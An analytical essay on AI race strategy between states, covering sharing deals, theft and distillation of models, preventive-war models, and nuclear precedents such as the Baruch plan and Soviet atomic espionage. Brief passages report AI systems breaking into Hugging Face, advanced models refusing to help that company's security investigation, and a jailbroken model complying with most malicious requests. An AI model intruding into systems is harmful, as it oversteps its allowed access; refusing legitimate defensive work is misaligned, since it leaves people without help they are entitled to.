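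The superpowers began revising the treaty in the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968. By then, Article III said that inspections must not hamper economic or technological development. Article IV committed all members to help with the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Stafford and Trager see this as an example of the middle range. The nuclear powers made concessions because several countries could soon have built a bomb, and most of the others were far enough from building one to prefer the help.

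Historians and political scientists disagree about how much the bargain explains. Swango argues that the United States hadn't committed to giving civilian nuclear help when it joined the treaty, and notes that it shared nuclear technology with some countries that weren't members. Other studies have found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons later. But India's nuclear explosion in 1974 led most major suppliers to demand non-proliferation commitments in return for help, and Gibbons finds that the prospect of help then persuaded some countries to join.

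Coercion also played a part. Coe et al. argue that the superpowers worked together to force some countries to comply, and could do so only because most countries complied voluntarily. *The End of Inhibition?* (Bell et al., 2023) attributes the success of American non-proliferation policy to the country's military and economic power, agreement at home and international legitimacy. If these accounts are right, the treaty did not enforce itself.

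It is also an awkward precedent for AI because the two main rivals were on the same side, jointly asking weaker countries to stay out of the race. The closest AI equivalent would be the United States and China agreeing to keep frontier AI from all other countries and sharing some of its benefits with them in return. A deal in which China gives up the race and lets the United States win would be quite different.

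Many countries without nuclear weapons could also rely on a nuclear-armed ally. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, recommends security guarantees for countries that agree not to develop autonomous weapons and other new technologies. But the United States can't credibly protect China against the United States. Stafford and Trager accept that small countries under a major power's protection will take risks that major powers won't.

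Sharing one use of a technology while forbidding another is also easier with nuclear technology than with AI. Vaynman and Volpe, as described by Katzke and Futerman, argue that arms control is most likely to succeed when military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and the technology isn't deeply integrated into society. A power station is visibly different from a bomb, even though some of the knowledge overlaps. With AI, the same discovery might improve systems for medical assistance, weapons design and AI research. The leader could therefore find it hard to share "basic" AI without also helping the laggard towards transformative AI.

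### What if the laggard could attack?

In the model, the laggard can accept the deal or race, but it can't start a war. Stafford and Trager leave conflict and sabotage to later work. Under their deal, the leader still withholds the last discovery and wins, after which the laggard loses 4 in every period. A government that fears domination would be agreeing to it in return for useful technology before then.

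A simple extension of the worked case shows what an attack option would change. Suppose an attack would certainly stop all research on both sides for good and leave each state with the benefits it already had. The laggard would then attack if the war cost it less than the future it was avoiding:

| Laggard's situation | It attacks if war costs it less than |
| --- | --- |
| The deal is working | 2.4 |
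| The deal has failed and it is racing from two discoveries behind | 4.7 |
| The deal has failed and it is racing from four discoveries behind | 10.2 |
| It knows that the leader will reach transformative AI this period | About 76 |

Sharing reduces the laggard's incentive to attack, by roughly half at a gap of two, so it prevents war if war costs between 2.4 and 4.7 times as much as one period's research. If war costs less than that, the laggard attacks despite the deal.

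The laggard's ability to attack could also help enforce the deal. In the original model, the leader stops sharing at a gap of three because it isn't very worried about a race. If it withholds a discovery, the laggard falls four behind. If war would cost the laggard between 2.4 and 10.2, the laggard has a reason to attack if the leader stops sharing but not while sharing continues. The leader knows this, so it keeps sharing.

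Such a threat is believable only if the attacker would lose fairly little by carrying it out. A threat of major war between nuclear powers fails that test, but a threat of sabotage is more plausible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses a regime in which countries deter one another's dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. It warns that early agreements against secrecy may be essential, since countries might otherwise suspect each other of running projects that nobody could detect.

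The biggest change comes near the end of the race, if the laggard can see transformative AI coming. In the model, it always arrives as a surprise. With warning, the laggard would have reason to accept shared discoveries for years and then attack just before transformative AI arrives. One period before it arrives, the prospect of losing 4 per period forever is worth about −76 to the laggard, and the leader has nothing left to offer because it won't share the last discovery. The deal is therefore least able to prevent war at that point, when the laggard's expected loss is greatest.

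Research on nuclear weapons suggests that states might well wait like this. In a model by Bas and Coe, a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme waits to attack until the rival seems about to succeed. Because it sees the programme's progress imperfectly, it may attack by mistake or fail to attack in time.

Bas and Coe also study deals to stop such programmes, in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018). They find that a deal is most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. The threat of immediate war backs a late deal, but the deal also has to be more generous. A state that expects a more generous deal later will refuse an early one and continue its programme. In the AI case, the leader is the state with the programme. It might reject limits now because it expects the laggard to offer more for them when transformative AI is near.

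Sharing transformative AI would directly address the laggard's fear, but the deal can't enforce that last step, because the laggard's threat to resume racing is worthless once the leader has won. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes the same problem. In its games, agreements protecting each state's autonomy and values were often necessary for the best outcomes. The paper proposes very robust technical and institutional safeguards to stop the winner from breaking its promise, with some cooperation in building them into AI systems and outside oversight of development.

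Making it less terrible to lose could also help a deal enforce itself. In the worked case, the laggard prefers the deal to a costless attack today if it expects to lose less than about 3.7 per period after the leader wins. If it expected to lose only 1 per period, even a last-minute attack would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 19, instead of 76. If the leader still feared losing as much as before, it would also keep sharing when it was one or two discoveries ahead.

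## Does tolerating theft and leakage have the same effect as sharing?

A leading country's AI can spread even if the country doesn't share it. If Chinese spies can copy American models, and Chinese developers can use distillation to reproduce much of what the spies don't steal, the United States can't stay far ahead for long. China would then have less reason to fear an American decisive strategic advantage, and less reason to attack.

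The idea that theft makes leads short-lived comes from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They doubt that a one-step lead in AI would give a state a decisive advantage over its rival. If capability came in numbered levels, a state might need to be at level 30 while its rival was still at level 15, and theft makes such a gap hard to open. On a five-level security scale, only the top level protects a company against the best-funded state operations. By most accounts AI companies are at security level 2 or 3, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't expect a few months of quick fixes to get them to level 4 or 5.

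One argument against racing is that theft and sabotage can remove the advantage of racing alone. In one illustrative set of payoffs, each state gets 3 if neither races, while a state that races alone gets 4 if there is no theft or sabotage. Accounting for theft and sabotage lowers the 4 to 3, so a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back.

Rendall and colleagues mention the same idea when discussing fears of a first strike. They cite *Against racing to AGI* and an August 2026 New York Times interview with Helen Toner, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote *Against racing to AGI* and also co-wrote this paper with Rendall, so Toner is the only new source.

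The claim that short-lived leads bring peace is an inference that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't make. They expect a state that is falling behind to consider sabotage and missile strikes as well as theft. Leaks remove that state's reason to attack only if it expects its spies to keep succeeding.

Toner thinks China would probably succeed in stealing the best American models. In September 2025 she told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the United States was not on track to prevent it. Her best hope was that China would see little difference between closed models and the best open ones, and so wouldn't bother. If that is how China decides, it would put more effort into theft as the gap widened, which is also when it would have most to fear.

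### What is on record?

Distillation is the best documented channel. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA described Chinese distillation as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026).

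Compute leaks too. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites federal charges against a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced American chips to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. Until the Commerce Department's rule of November 2026, American law controlled the sale of chips but not this kind of remote access to them.

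It is harder to establish what spies have taken. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the American frontier laboratories. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies hadn't kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). At another House hearing a month earlier, some witnesses cautioned against broad anti-China measures, according to *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026). Warnings that the laboratories are exposed don't establish which models or methods have reached China. The public record probably understates theft, since successful thieves have no reason to disclose it.

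A lot of AI currently spreads from China through open release. *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (Chan, 2026) presents Moonshot's Kimi K3 as part of a contest between Chinese open-source models and American companies. When Kimi K3 came out in July, independent evaluators ranked it third on a capability index, behind two American systems (Cain, 2026, *China has subverted the AI race*).

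A Chinese model release doesn't directly reduce the American lead. But if a Chinese company distils an American model and publishes the result, everyone who downloads it gets some of the American model's abilities.

### How many months does leakage cost?

Anthropic estimated in May that American models were at least several months ahead. It thought the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both distillation and illicit or evasive access to chips. Epoch AI puts the average gap at seven months. If that is right, these leaks together would shorten the American lead by roughly 5 to 17 months.

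I expect the true figure is towards the low end. Anthropic, which gave the larger number, competes with the Chinese developers and wants tighter controls. Its number is also a forecast for 2028, and part of the difference would come from America's growing advantage in chips, which would widen the gap even if leakage stayed the same.

Anthropic doesn't divide the total between channels, and the channels overlap because distillation also needs chips. The clearest clue about compute is that Moonshot expects to lose six months or more per major release without overseas chips. For distillation, Z.AI's missed November release suggests that better safeguards can delay a developer by at least weeks. Stolen weights could close the whole gap at once, but the gap would start to reopen with the leader's next model.

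Some catching up would happen without leaks. The smallest gap Toner had seen was three months, between OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and DeepSeek's R1. She cited the view that o1 was the easiest reasoning model to reproduce, because the method was new and still needed little compute. As far as she knew, no Chinese company had yet matched OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, about nine months after its preview.

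### What does the leader get for a leak?

Theft can leave China with the same model as sharing would, but the leader gets nothing in return. In Stafford and Trager's sharing deal, the laggard stops racing because it wants the next instalment of the leader's technology. A laggard that steals the technology has promised nothing and can use it to race.

The leader could threaten to tighten security unless the laggard behaved well. But making that threat would mean admitting that it had allowed the leaks, which would be hard to explain to voters and to the companies that paid to train the models.

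Explicit agreements about theft also have a poor record. In 2015 President Obama and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that China would stop stealing American companies' trade secrets. Toner says the consensus is that China stopped but started again a few months later.

### Can the laggard tell tolerance from weak security?

A leak reassures the trailing state about the leader's intentions only if a hostile leader would have prevented it. Suppose China thinks the American government is equally likely to be restrained or bent on domination. Suppose also that leaks get through 90 per cent of the time under a restrained government, which allows them, and 80 per cent of the time under a domineering one, which has poor security. A leak would then raise China's estimate of the probability that the government is restrained from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent.

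An open offer is much stronger evidence of restraint than tolerated theft or leakage. Suppose a restrained government would make such an offer half the time and a domineering one only 5 per cent of the time. An offer would then raise a rival's estimate that the government is restrained from 50 to 91 per cent. These numbers are invented, but an offer would still be stronger evidence under most reasonable alternatives.

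The overseas data centres show how ambiguous toleration can be. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close the gap in the law, and by May the Senate still hadn't passed the bill. Beijing could have read the delay as tolerance or as ordinary slowness in Congress.

Once China has an American model, it makes little difference to the present balance of power whether America shared it or let it leak, but it does matter for the next model. A country that relies on leaks to keep up has to wonder whether each improvement in the leader's security is preparation for pulling ahead, even if the leader only wants to keep out criminals.

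### Does each side know what the laggard has?

A laggard that relies on theft learns little about the models it hasn't stolen. Distillation works only on models that the laggard can query, so it reveals little about the ones a company keeps for its own use. Even a spy who copies a model's weights may not know whether a better model exists, so a laggard with an excellent stolen model could still fear that its rival has a secret one.

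The leader may not know what it has lost, either, and this can cause a war that open sharing would have avoided. In the simple bargain from the first section, the prize is worth 1 and each side would lose 0.05 by fighting, whoever wins. Suppose the leader thinks it would win with probability 0.7, but the laggard has secretly stolen the leader's best model and knows the odds are even.

- The leader won't accept less than 0.65, which is what it expects from fighting.
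- The laggard expects 0.45 from fighting, so it won't let the leader have more than 0.55.

No division satisfies both sides. If both knew the odds were even, the leader would accept any share above 0.45, and they could settle. A secret leak is therefore dangerous when it changes the odds by more than the two sides would together save by not fighting.

The laggard could try to avoid this by revealing the theft, but then the leader would presumably fix its security. The leader might also not believe the claim, since a weak state would want to seem strong. With an open transfer, both governments at least know which model the laggard received.

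### Could the laggard use what it took?

Stealing a model doesn't give a country more computing power. Toner points to the AI 2027 scenario, in which China steals a leading model but can't make as much progress with it because China has less computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the total computing power Huawei produces at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

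The formula Cotra used for research progress gives a rough estimate of the effect of an 11-fold difference in compute. If both countries had the same model and equally productive researchers, and differed only in experimental compute, China's algorithms would improve at about 30 per cent of the American pace. If AI did nearly all the research, China would also have an eleventh as many AI researchers, and the pace would fall to about 9 per cent. In either case the stolen model would help, but China would soon be behind again.

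A sharing deal could include chips, as Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory would. The laggard can also get some chips through leakage, but it can't base its plans on smuggled supplies as it could on an agreed quota. So leaks may do less to calm a laggard than one would expect from the quality of the stolen models.

How much a thief gains also depends on its skill. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a thief has to be good at running and improving what it steals, but that AI systems may soon provide some of that expertise.

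### Who else gets it?

Tolerating theft differs from sharing because a leader can't choose who exploits weak security. Toner warns that if companies become fatalistic about Chinese theft, they might also be vulnerable to theft by North Korea, a terrorist group or a disaffected young person with a future chatbot.

Open release spreads a model furthest, because anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. Those safeguards may be weak to begin with. Anthropic cites a test by America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. Stanford REAP's *China's AI Heist* describes how open models are becoming small enough to run on laptops and phones, which makes their spread harder to contain.

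Wide access also has benefits, because defenders can use open models as freely as attackers can. When OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the most advanced American models refused to help its security team investigate. Cain reports that the team used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 instead, on machines it controlled. This is a reason to publish some models deliberately after testing them, but not to tolerate theft, since thieves would then choose which models get out.

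### The leader may strike before its lead leaks away

Leakage reduces the laggard's fear by weakening the leader, but the leader can then become the declining state. Suppose the leader's chance of winning a war is 0.7 today and will fall to 0.5 once the laggard has copied its AI. With the values from the first worked example (δ = 0.9 and a cost of war of 1), fighting today is worth 6 to the leader, while waiting is worth only 4.6, even if the laggard concedes the whole of today's benefit. The leader therefore attacks, as it would if it expected its chance of winning to fall to anything below about 0.66.

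That calculation assumes the leader knows when the leak will happen. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, model the more realistic case in which the leader doesn't know. One state has a new military technology, and in each period its rival has some chance, s, of acquiring it, which depends partly on how good the rival is at espionage. As in Fearon's model, the most the rival can offer before it acquires the technology is the whole benefit in each period.

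Let p be the leader's chance of winning while it alone has the technology, and q its chance once both have it. War costs the leader c_A and the laggard c_B in every later period. The leader attacks if:

p − c_A + [sδ/(1 − δ)] × (p − q − c_A − c_B) > 1

The leader attacks only if the drop in its chances, p − q, is larger than the combined cost of war. Above that threshold, war becomes more likely as s rises. The table shows the results for a drop from 0.7 to 0.5, again with δ = 0.9.

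| Cost of war to each side, per period | The leader attacks if the laggard's chance of getting the technology each period is above | Average wait at that chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 26% | 3.8 periods |
| 0.05 | 39% | 2.6 periods |
| 0.07 | 69% | 1.5 periods |
| 0.08 | It never attacks | – |

With a cost of 0.05, a leader will wait if its security keeps the chance at 20 per cent a period. If leaks raise the chance to 50 per cent, the leader will attack, so tolerating theft would have caused the war.

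The two models can predict different outcomes. A one-off cost of 1 is equivalent to 0.1 per period, and at that cost the leader in Bas and Coe's model stays at peace even if it is certain to lose its monopoly in the next period. Bas and Coe assume that the leader will keep what the two sides save by not fighting, so waiting is worth 6.4 to it instead of 4.6. Whether a leader strikes therefore depends partly on how well it expects to bargain after the leak.

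The combined harm of a nuclear war to the United States and China would almost certainly outweigh any plausible drop in the odds. A limited attack is more worrying. Bas and Coe leave limited attacks out of their model for simplicity, but say that states would launch them for the same reasons. An American government that believed China had just stolen a crucial model might sabotage the data centres that could run it.

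A government that has chosen to tolerate leaks is unlikely to do this, since it has presumably accepted the result. The danger comes from leaks the government didn't want, or from a new government that rejects its predecessor's choice.

### Muskets, and what the leader can see

Bas and Coe cite the Musket Wars in New Zealand as an example of a leader attacking. In the early nineteenth century, Maori tribes on the northern coast got muskets from European traders before tribes further south did. They then attacked neighbours who had no muskets, and the wars lasted almost 30 years. By some estimates, the Maori population fell by more than a quarter.

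Bas and Coe think the northern tribes attacked because they expected their advantage to disappear as the traders visited other places. That may be right, but muskets also made conquest easier, and the tribes might have attacked even if they had expected to keep their monopoly. The tribes' enemies also had no deterrent comparable to China's nuclear weapons.

As with the nuclear programmes in the previous section, a leader has reason not to act until the laggard seems close to success. A laggard that hides its progress may therefore succeed before the leader acts, as Bas and Coe suggest happened with the Soviet atomic bomb. A laggard can't reassure the leader by denying that it is close, because it would deny this either way.

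The laggard has reason to keep its theft secret while it is under way, but that secrecy can lead the leader to misjudge the odds afterwards. An agreed transfer avoids this trade-off because the leader has already consented to the change in power.

### Leaks may be safer before the breakthrough

Bas and Coe also consider a period in which neither side has the new technology but both can see it coming. This is closer to the present situation, since nobody has yet built AI that would give its owner a decisive advantage. War is more likely in such a period if one side has a much better chance of getting the technology first.

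Suppose two rival states would have even odds in a war today, and a state that alone had the technology would have an 80 per cent chance of winning. In the next period, the leader has a 30 per cent chance of acquiring the technology and the laggard has a 10 per cent chance. The leader's chance of winning is then expected to rise by six percentage points. If leaked research raises the laggard's chance of acquiring the technology to 30 per cent as well, the expected change is zero.

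Early leaks of research can therefore make a rivalry more stable, while a later leak of the finished system may not. Once the leader has a decisive advantage and expects leaks to end it, it has a reason to use that advantage quickly. But both governments may fail to recognise the breakthrough when it happens. Bas and Coe add that states which can't foresee a new technology's effects have little reason to fight over it, because most new technologies change the balance of power only modestly.

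### The case for strong security

In his 2024 essay *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner complained that leading AI companies could barely defend themselves against amateur hackers. He wanted companies to be able to protect the far more powerful systems he expected later, and wasn't worried about the theft of GPT-4, then one of the strongest models.

A government that tolerates leaks now may not be able to stop them when the stakes rise. If strong security takes much longer than a few months to build, the government has to start well before it knows which model will matter. It also can't recover research that has already leaked.

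Theft would also leave the leader less time for safety work. Suppose a company wants to spend five months testing a powerful new model, and its nearest rival is seven months behind. The company can finish the tests and still release first. If the rival steals the model on the first day of testing, it can use the model at once, and the company will be under pressure to cut the tests short. Anthropic expects a neck-and-neck race to put companies under the same pressure and to make governments reluctant to regulate.

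A lead doesn't guarantee that the leader will use the extra time well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before the next one replaces it. A leader that keeps racing gains little safety from its lead, even if its security is excellent. Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to hold developers to account.

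Very strong security could also revive the lagging state's original fear, because a lead that nobody can steal might become decisive. That is probably the best argument for tolerating some leaks. But measures that stop criminals and weaker states would prevent much of the harm from wider spread, even if China's best spies could still get through.

Better security would also make a sharing deal more valuable. China has little reason to accept inspections or limits in return for a model that it expects to steal anyway. If the United States could prevent theft of its models, it could decide which ones to offer and what to ask for in return.

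## What happened when decisive military technology was offered or leaked before?

From 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed putting them under international control. Soviet spies had already obtained much of what its scientists knew. In 1986 President Reagan offered to share a defence against nuclear missiles with Moscow. These episodes are probably the closest precedents for sharing frontier AI or letting it leak, but they are imperfect because no American government ever deliberately gave its main rival a decisive weapon.

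### Stimson's direct approach

A month after the bombing of Hiroshima, *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) proposed inviting the Soviet Union into a partnership. Stimson guessed that the Soviets would need four to twenty years to learn how to make the bomb, but he thought the date mattered much less than whether they would be willing partners by then.

Stimson proposed sharing control of the atomic bomb, but not its design. Under his plan, the United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would also lock away its existing bombs if all three governments agreed never to use one without the others' consent. The three might later share civilian uses of atomic energy.

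He accepted that this might help the Soviets start production a little sooner. He was more worried about continuing to negotiate with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", which he expected to make them more suspicious and spur them to work harder.

In July 1945, US Secretary of War Henry Stimson wanted to explore using the American head start on the atomic bomb to press for constitutional government in the Soviet Union before sharing anything. By September he had decided that Moscow would resent such a demand so much that it would do more harm than good.

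After the cabinet discussed the plan on 21 September, Patterson backed it in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. Groves and Bush, two leaders of the wartime bomb effort, suggested that the United States go first by voluntarily making its bomb material unusable in weapons without a period of preparation. This would have been a real concession, but the United States could have reversed it.

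Truman agreed with Britain and Canada in November to work through the United Nations, and the Soviet Union joined them in December, according to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress (Wu, 1972). Stimson had advised against starting with a large international group because he thought the Soviets wouldn't take it seriously. Because Truman didn't make the Soviets a direct offer, we don't know how they would have answered one.

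### An international owner for the bomb

In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal finished a more ambitious plan. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the raw materials, the plants and the stocks of bomb material. The authority would spread the plants among countries so that none had a marked advantage.

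A government could still seize the plants on its territory, but everyone else would see it happen. According to Wu, the consultants estimated that the government would then need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat.

The report distinguished knowledge from physical plants. The United States could transfer plants on a schedule, and it would keep its advantage if the plan broke down before then. Knowledge was harder to control. Even theoretical knowledge would let a rival skip designs that didn't work and run parts of its programme in parallel.

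The consultants thought that disclosing the theory might save a rival "a year or so", or no time. A year would be a quarter of a four-year American monopoly, but only a twentieth of a twenty-year one. Either way, the rival would still need a large programme lasting many years.

### Who gives up what first?

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by Truman, presented the American proposal to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept most of the Acheson–Lilienthal plan but added automatic punishment for violators, which no country could veto. Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that this went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. Their two groups had unanimously opposed the idea as unworkable.

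Attacking the veto was awkward for the United States, which had insisted on one for itself when the UN was founded because it wouldn't let other countries order American troops into action.

In *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, Evatt reported Baruch's proposed sequence to the Australian government. Once a system of control and punishments was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and give the authority full information on how to make them. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. According to OSTI's *International Control*, he wanted to ban making, holding and using atomic weapons first, and consider how to enforce the ban only afterwards.

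| | Baruch's order | Gromyko's order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Control of mines and plants, with punishments that no country can veto | A ban, and destruction of existing bombs |
| Later | The United States gives up its bombs and know-how | Measures to check that everyone is complying |
| If the deal collapses halfway | The United States still has bombs, and the Soviet Union has opened its mines and factories to foreigners | The United States has no bombs, and the Soviet Union may have a secret programme |

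Each side was asking the other to take the greater risk first. Vannevar Bush, who sat on Acheson's committee, argued that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If the United States gave up its monopoly in one step, the Soviets would be stronger.

To Moscow, the American promise looked weak. Acheson wrote in his covering letter that the plan didn't require the United States to stop making bombs at the start, and that Washington would decide when to stop. Truman told Baruch not to "throw away our gun" until the rest of the world couldn't arm. During the negotiations the Americans promised to scrap their bombs once effective safeguards existed, but never said exactly when that would be.

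The plan had a commitment problem of the kind Fearon and Powell describe. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop work on its own bomb in return for something the United States would do later, from a stronger position and on a date it chose. A National Library of New Zealand document records the complaint that the plan "postponed everything essential".

The two sides could in principle have traded small concessions, so that neither had much to lose at any one step, and they had agreed to this in general terms. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* reproduces the commission's instructions to work in separate stages, each meant to build confidence for the next. But the commission couldn't agree on what happened at each stage, or even on what "destruction" meant. Taking a bomb apart leaves its nuclear fuel, which can go into another bomb.

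In one way, scrapping American bombs would have been easier to reverse than letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. American scientists would still have known how to build bombs, but the Soviet Union couldn't have taken back what the inspectors had learned about where its factories were.

### Would better terms have worked?

Stimson's proposals might not have stopped Stalin from building a bomb. Documents from Stalin's files in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks on the plan closely. But Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, before Stimson wrote his memorandum. About forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin wouldn't have given up on building a bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't give up his.

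Stalin made one concession in November 1946, when he approved a call for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system. The concession was smaller than it seemed, because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Council and would accept only periodic inspections of sites that a country had declared.

The commission adopted the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never approved it.

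The Soviets had good reason to distrust the offer, and they could expect to build a bomb themselves if they refused it. Like a laggard close behind the leader in Stafford and Trager's model, they had little reason to stop racing. They were closer to a bomb than most Americans realised, partly because of their spies.

### What Fuchs and Hall passed on

Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to wait until its last stage for information on how to make bombs. They already had much of it from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team that joined the American project. Fuchs worked on uranium in New York and then on weapons at the Los Alamos laboratory from August 1944 to June 1946.

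A congressional staff study, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), explains why Fuchs's information was so useful. The Americans had built three plants to produce uranium-235, each using a different process, because they didn't know which would work best. Gaseous diffusion, the process Fuchs knew, turned out to be far superior. He also had access to everything about weapon design at Los Alamos. The Soviets could therefore avoid many of the mistakes the Americans had made.

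Theodore Hall was a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos. A 1997 book found that he was the first to tell the Soviets about implosion, the new way of setting off a bomb, according to *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years*, an Associated Press report in The Spokesman-Review. He sent them a written description through a former roommate in late 1944. American intelligence officials later identified him from decoded Soviet cables. The Moscow Times' *US Files Reveal Extent of Soviet Infiltration* reports that he and Fuchs both told Moscow about the first atomic test. The Soviets could check these two well-placed sources against each other, so they had less need to trust either.

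Hall never admitted to a specific act of spying. But he wrote in 1997 that in 1944 he had worried about an American monopoly on atomic weapons, especially if a depression followed the war. That worry is an early version of the argument for letting AI leak.

Hall may have given a different reason at the time. Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall* quotes him telling his Soviet contact that the Soviet Union was the only country that could be trusted with such a weapon. He added that nobody could take the bomb away from the others, so a balance of power may have been his second choice. Neither this account nor Hall's later one is conclusive, because the contact had his own reasons to report such loyalty and Hall had fifty years to reconsider his motives.

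### How much time did they save?

The congressional study estimated that spying sped up the Soviet bomb project by 18 months or more. It based this estimate on how much further ahead the American project would have been if its scientists had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned by the end of 1945.

This method is rough, and the list of spies is odd. It leaves out Hall, whose role wasn't yet public, and includes Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, after the Soviets had already tested a bomb. By the study's own account, he may have passed on nothing before he left. Later historians have mostly estimated that spying saved the Soviets one to two years.

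If spies sped up the Soviet bomb by 18 months, the first Soviet test would have come in about February 1951 without them, instead of August 1949. They would then have shortened the American nuclear monopoly by roughly a quarter, from about five and a half years to four.

### Did the leak prevent a war?

ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024) presents the journalist David Lindorff's case that Hall and Fuchs made the world safer by ending the American nuclear monopoly and helping bring about mutual assured destruction, in which neither side can attack without being destroyed itself.

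But the Soviets would have built a bomb without the spies, a year or two later. The spies can only have prevented a war that the United States would have started during that delay, or perhaps soon afterwards, when the Soviet arsenal would have been smaller than it actually was. Whether they did depends on how close the United States came to starting one.

Some Americans wanted to preserve the US atomic monopoly by force. In early 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any country's capacity to make atomic weapons unless it fully trusted that country. In Bas and Coe's model, a leading state that expects to lose its monopoly has an incentive to do this. Truman's government never adopted the idea.

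One reason is that the bomb wasn't yet decisive. The United States had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949 a secret panel of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but wouldn't by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

The monopoly also gave the United States little leverage in peacetime. According to Wu, it could not use the bomb to influence the shifts in power of those years, when communist governments took control in Eastern Europe and the Soviets blockaded Berlin. The bomb may still have discouraged something worse.

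American leaders also did not know how little time they had. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviets would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953, but they tested their first one the next month. Because the spying was secret, the Americans had no clear last chance to attack before the Soviets had the bomb. An open transfer would have given them that chance, but a government that had agreed to the transfer would have been unlikely to attack.

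The debate continued after the test because the United States still had far more bombs. NSC-68, a policy paper completed in April 1950 by a group under the official Paul Nitze, considered a surprise attack and rejected it. The group thought an attack wouldn't make Moscow surrender, would leave the Soviets able to dominate most of Europe and Asia, and would be repugnant to many Americans.

In August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The administration disowned the speech. The Air Force then suspended the head of its war college, who had talked of destroying the Soviet atomic sites, and Truman said on the radio that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

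Most of these reasons applied before the Soviets had a bomb, so the spies probably didn't prevent an American attack. A few dozen more American bombs could have changed the military argument in 1950, but not the moral one.

The leak had other effects that Hall's argument leaves out. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) recounts that four days after Fuchs signed his confession in January 1950, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. The Fuchs case may not have affected that decision, but it did influence a second order soon afterwards, so discovering the leak helped speed up the American program.

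Stalin also approved North Korea's invasion of the South less than a year after the first Soviet atomic test. The bomb may have made him bolder, though the communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from South Korea had changed his position too.

### Reagan offers to share missile defence

In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space. A working shield could be as threatening as a new weapon, because the side that had it could strike first and then block the other side's remaining missiles. Reagan responded by promising to share the shield with the Soviets.

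Ronald Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986. According to the American record of the first afternoon, the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Reagan proposed a treaty that would commit the United States to sharing the benefits of missile defence as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles.

Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take this seriously. The United States was unwilling to give the Soviets oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories, he said, so sharing high technology would take a "second American Revolution". Reagan said he would abandon the project if he thought its benefits wouldn't be shared. Gorbachev doubted that Reagan knew what the project contained.

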